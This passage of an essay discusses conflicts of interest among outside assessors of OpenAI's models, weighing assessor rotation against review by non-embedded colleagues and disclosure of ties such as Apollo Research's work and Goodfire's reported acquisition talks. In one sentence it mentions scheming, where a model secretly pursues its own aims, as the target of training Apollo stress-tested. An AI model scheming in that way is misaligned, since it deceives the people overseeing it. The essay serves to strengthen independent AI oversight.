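An assessor may soften a finding because it hopes for more work or because its staff have made friends at the company. Embedding makes friendship more likely, since assessors may spend months sharing an office with the people they examine. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors or having non-embedded colleagues review their findings. Rotation loses some of the knowledge that makes embedding useful, so review by a non-embedded colleague is probably the better choice while experienced assessors are scarce.

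A complete ban on past connections would exclude too many qualified people. Requiring disclosure is more realistic, and some assessors' ties to OpenAI warrant it. Apollo Research, for example, has worked with the company to stress-test training designed to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. This experience should help Apollo find problems, but it also means Apollo may have to judge a method it helped test, which internal auditors' rules are meant to prevent.

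Goodfire's position is more difficult. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but its owners now know that the company it is assessing might pay a great deal for it. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period can stop an assessor from taking a job at OpenAI soon after reviewing it, but a separate clause would be needed to stop OpenAI from buying the assessor's employer.
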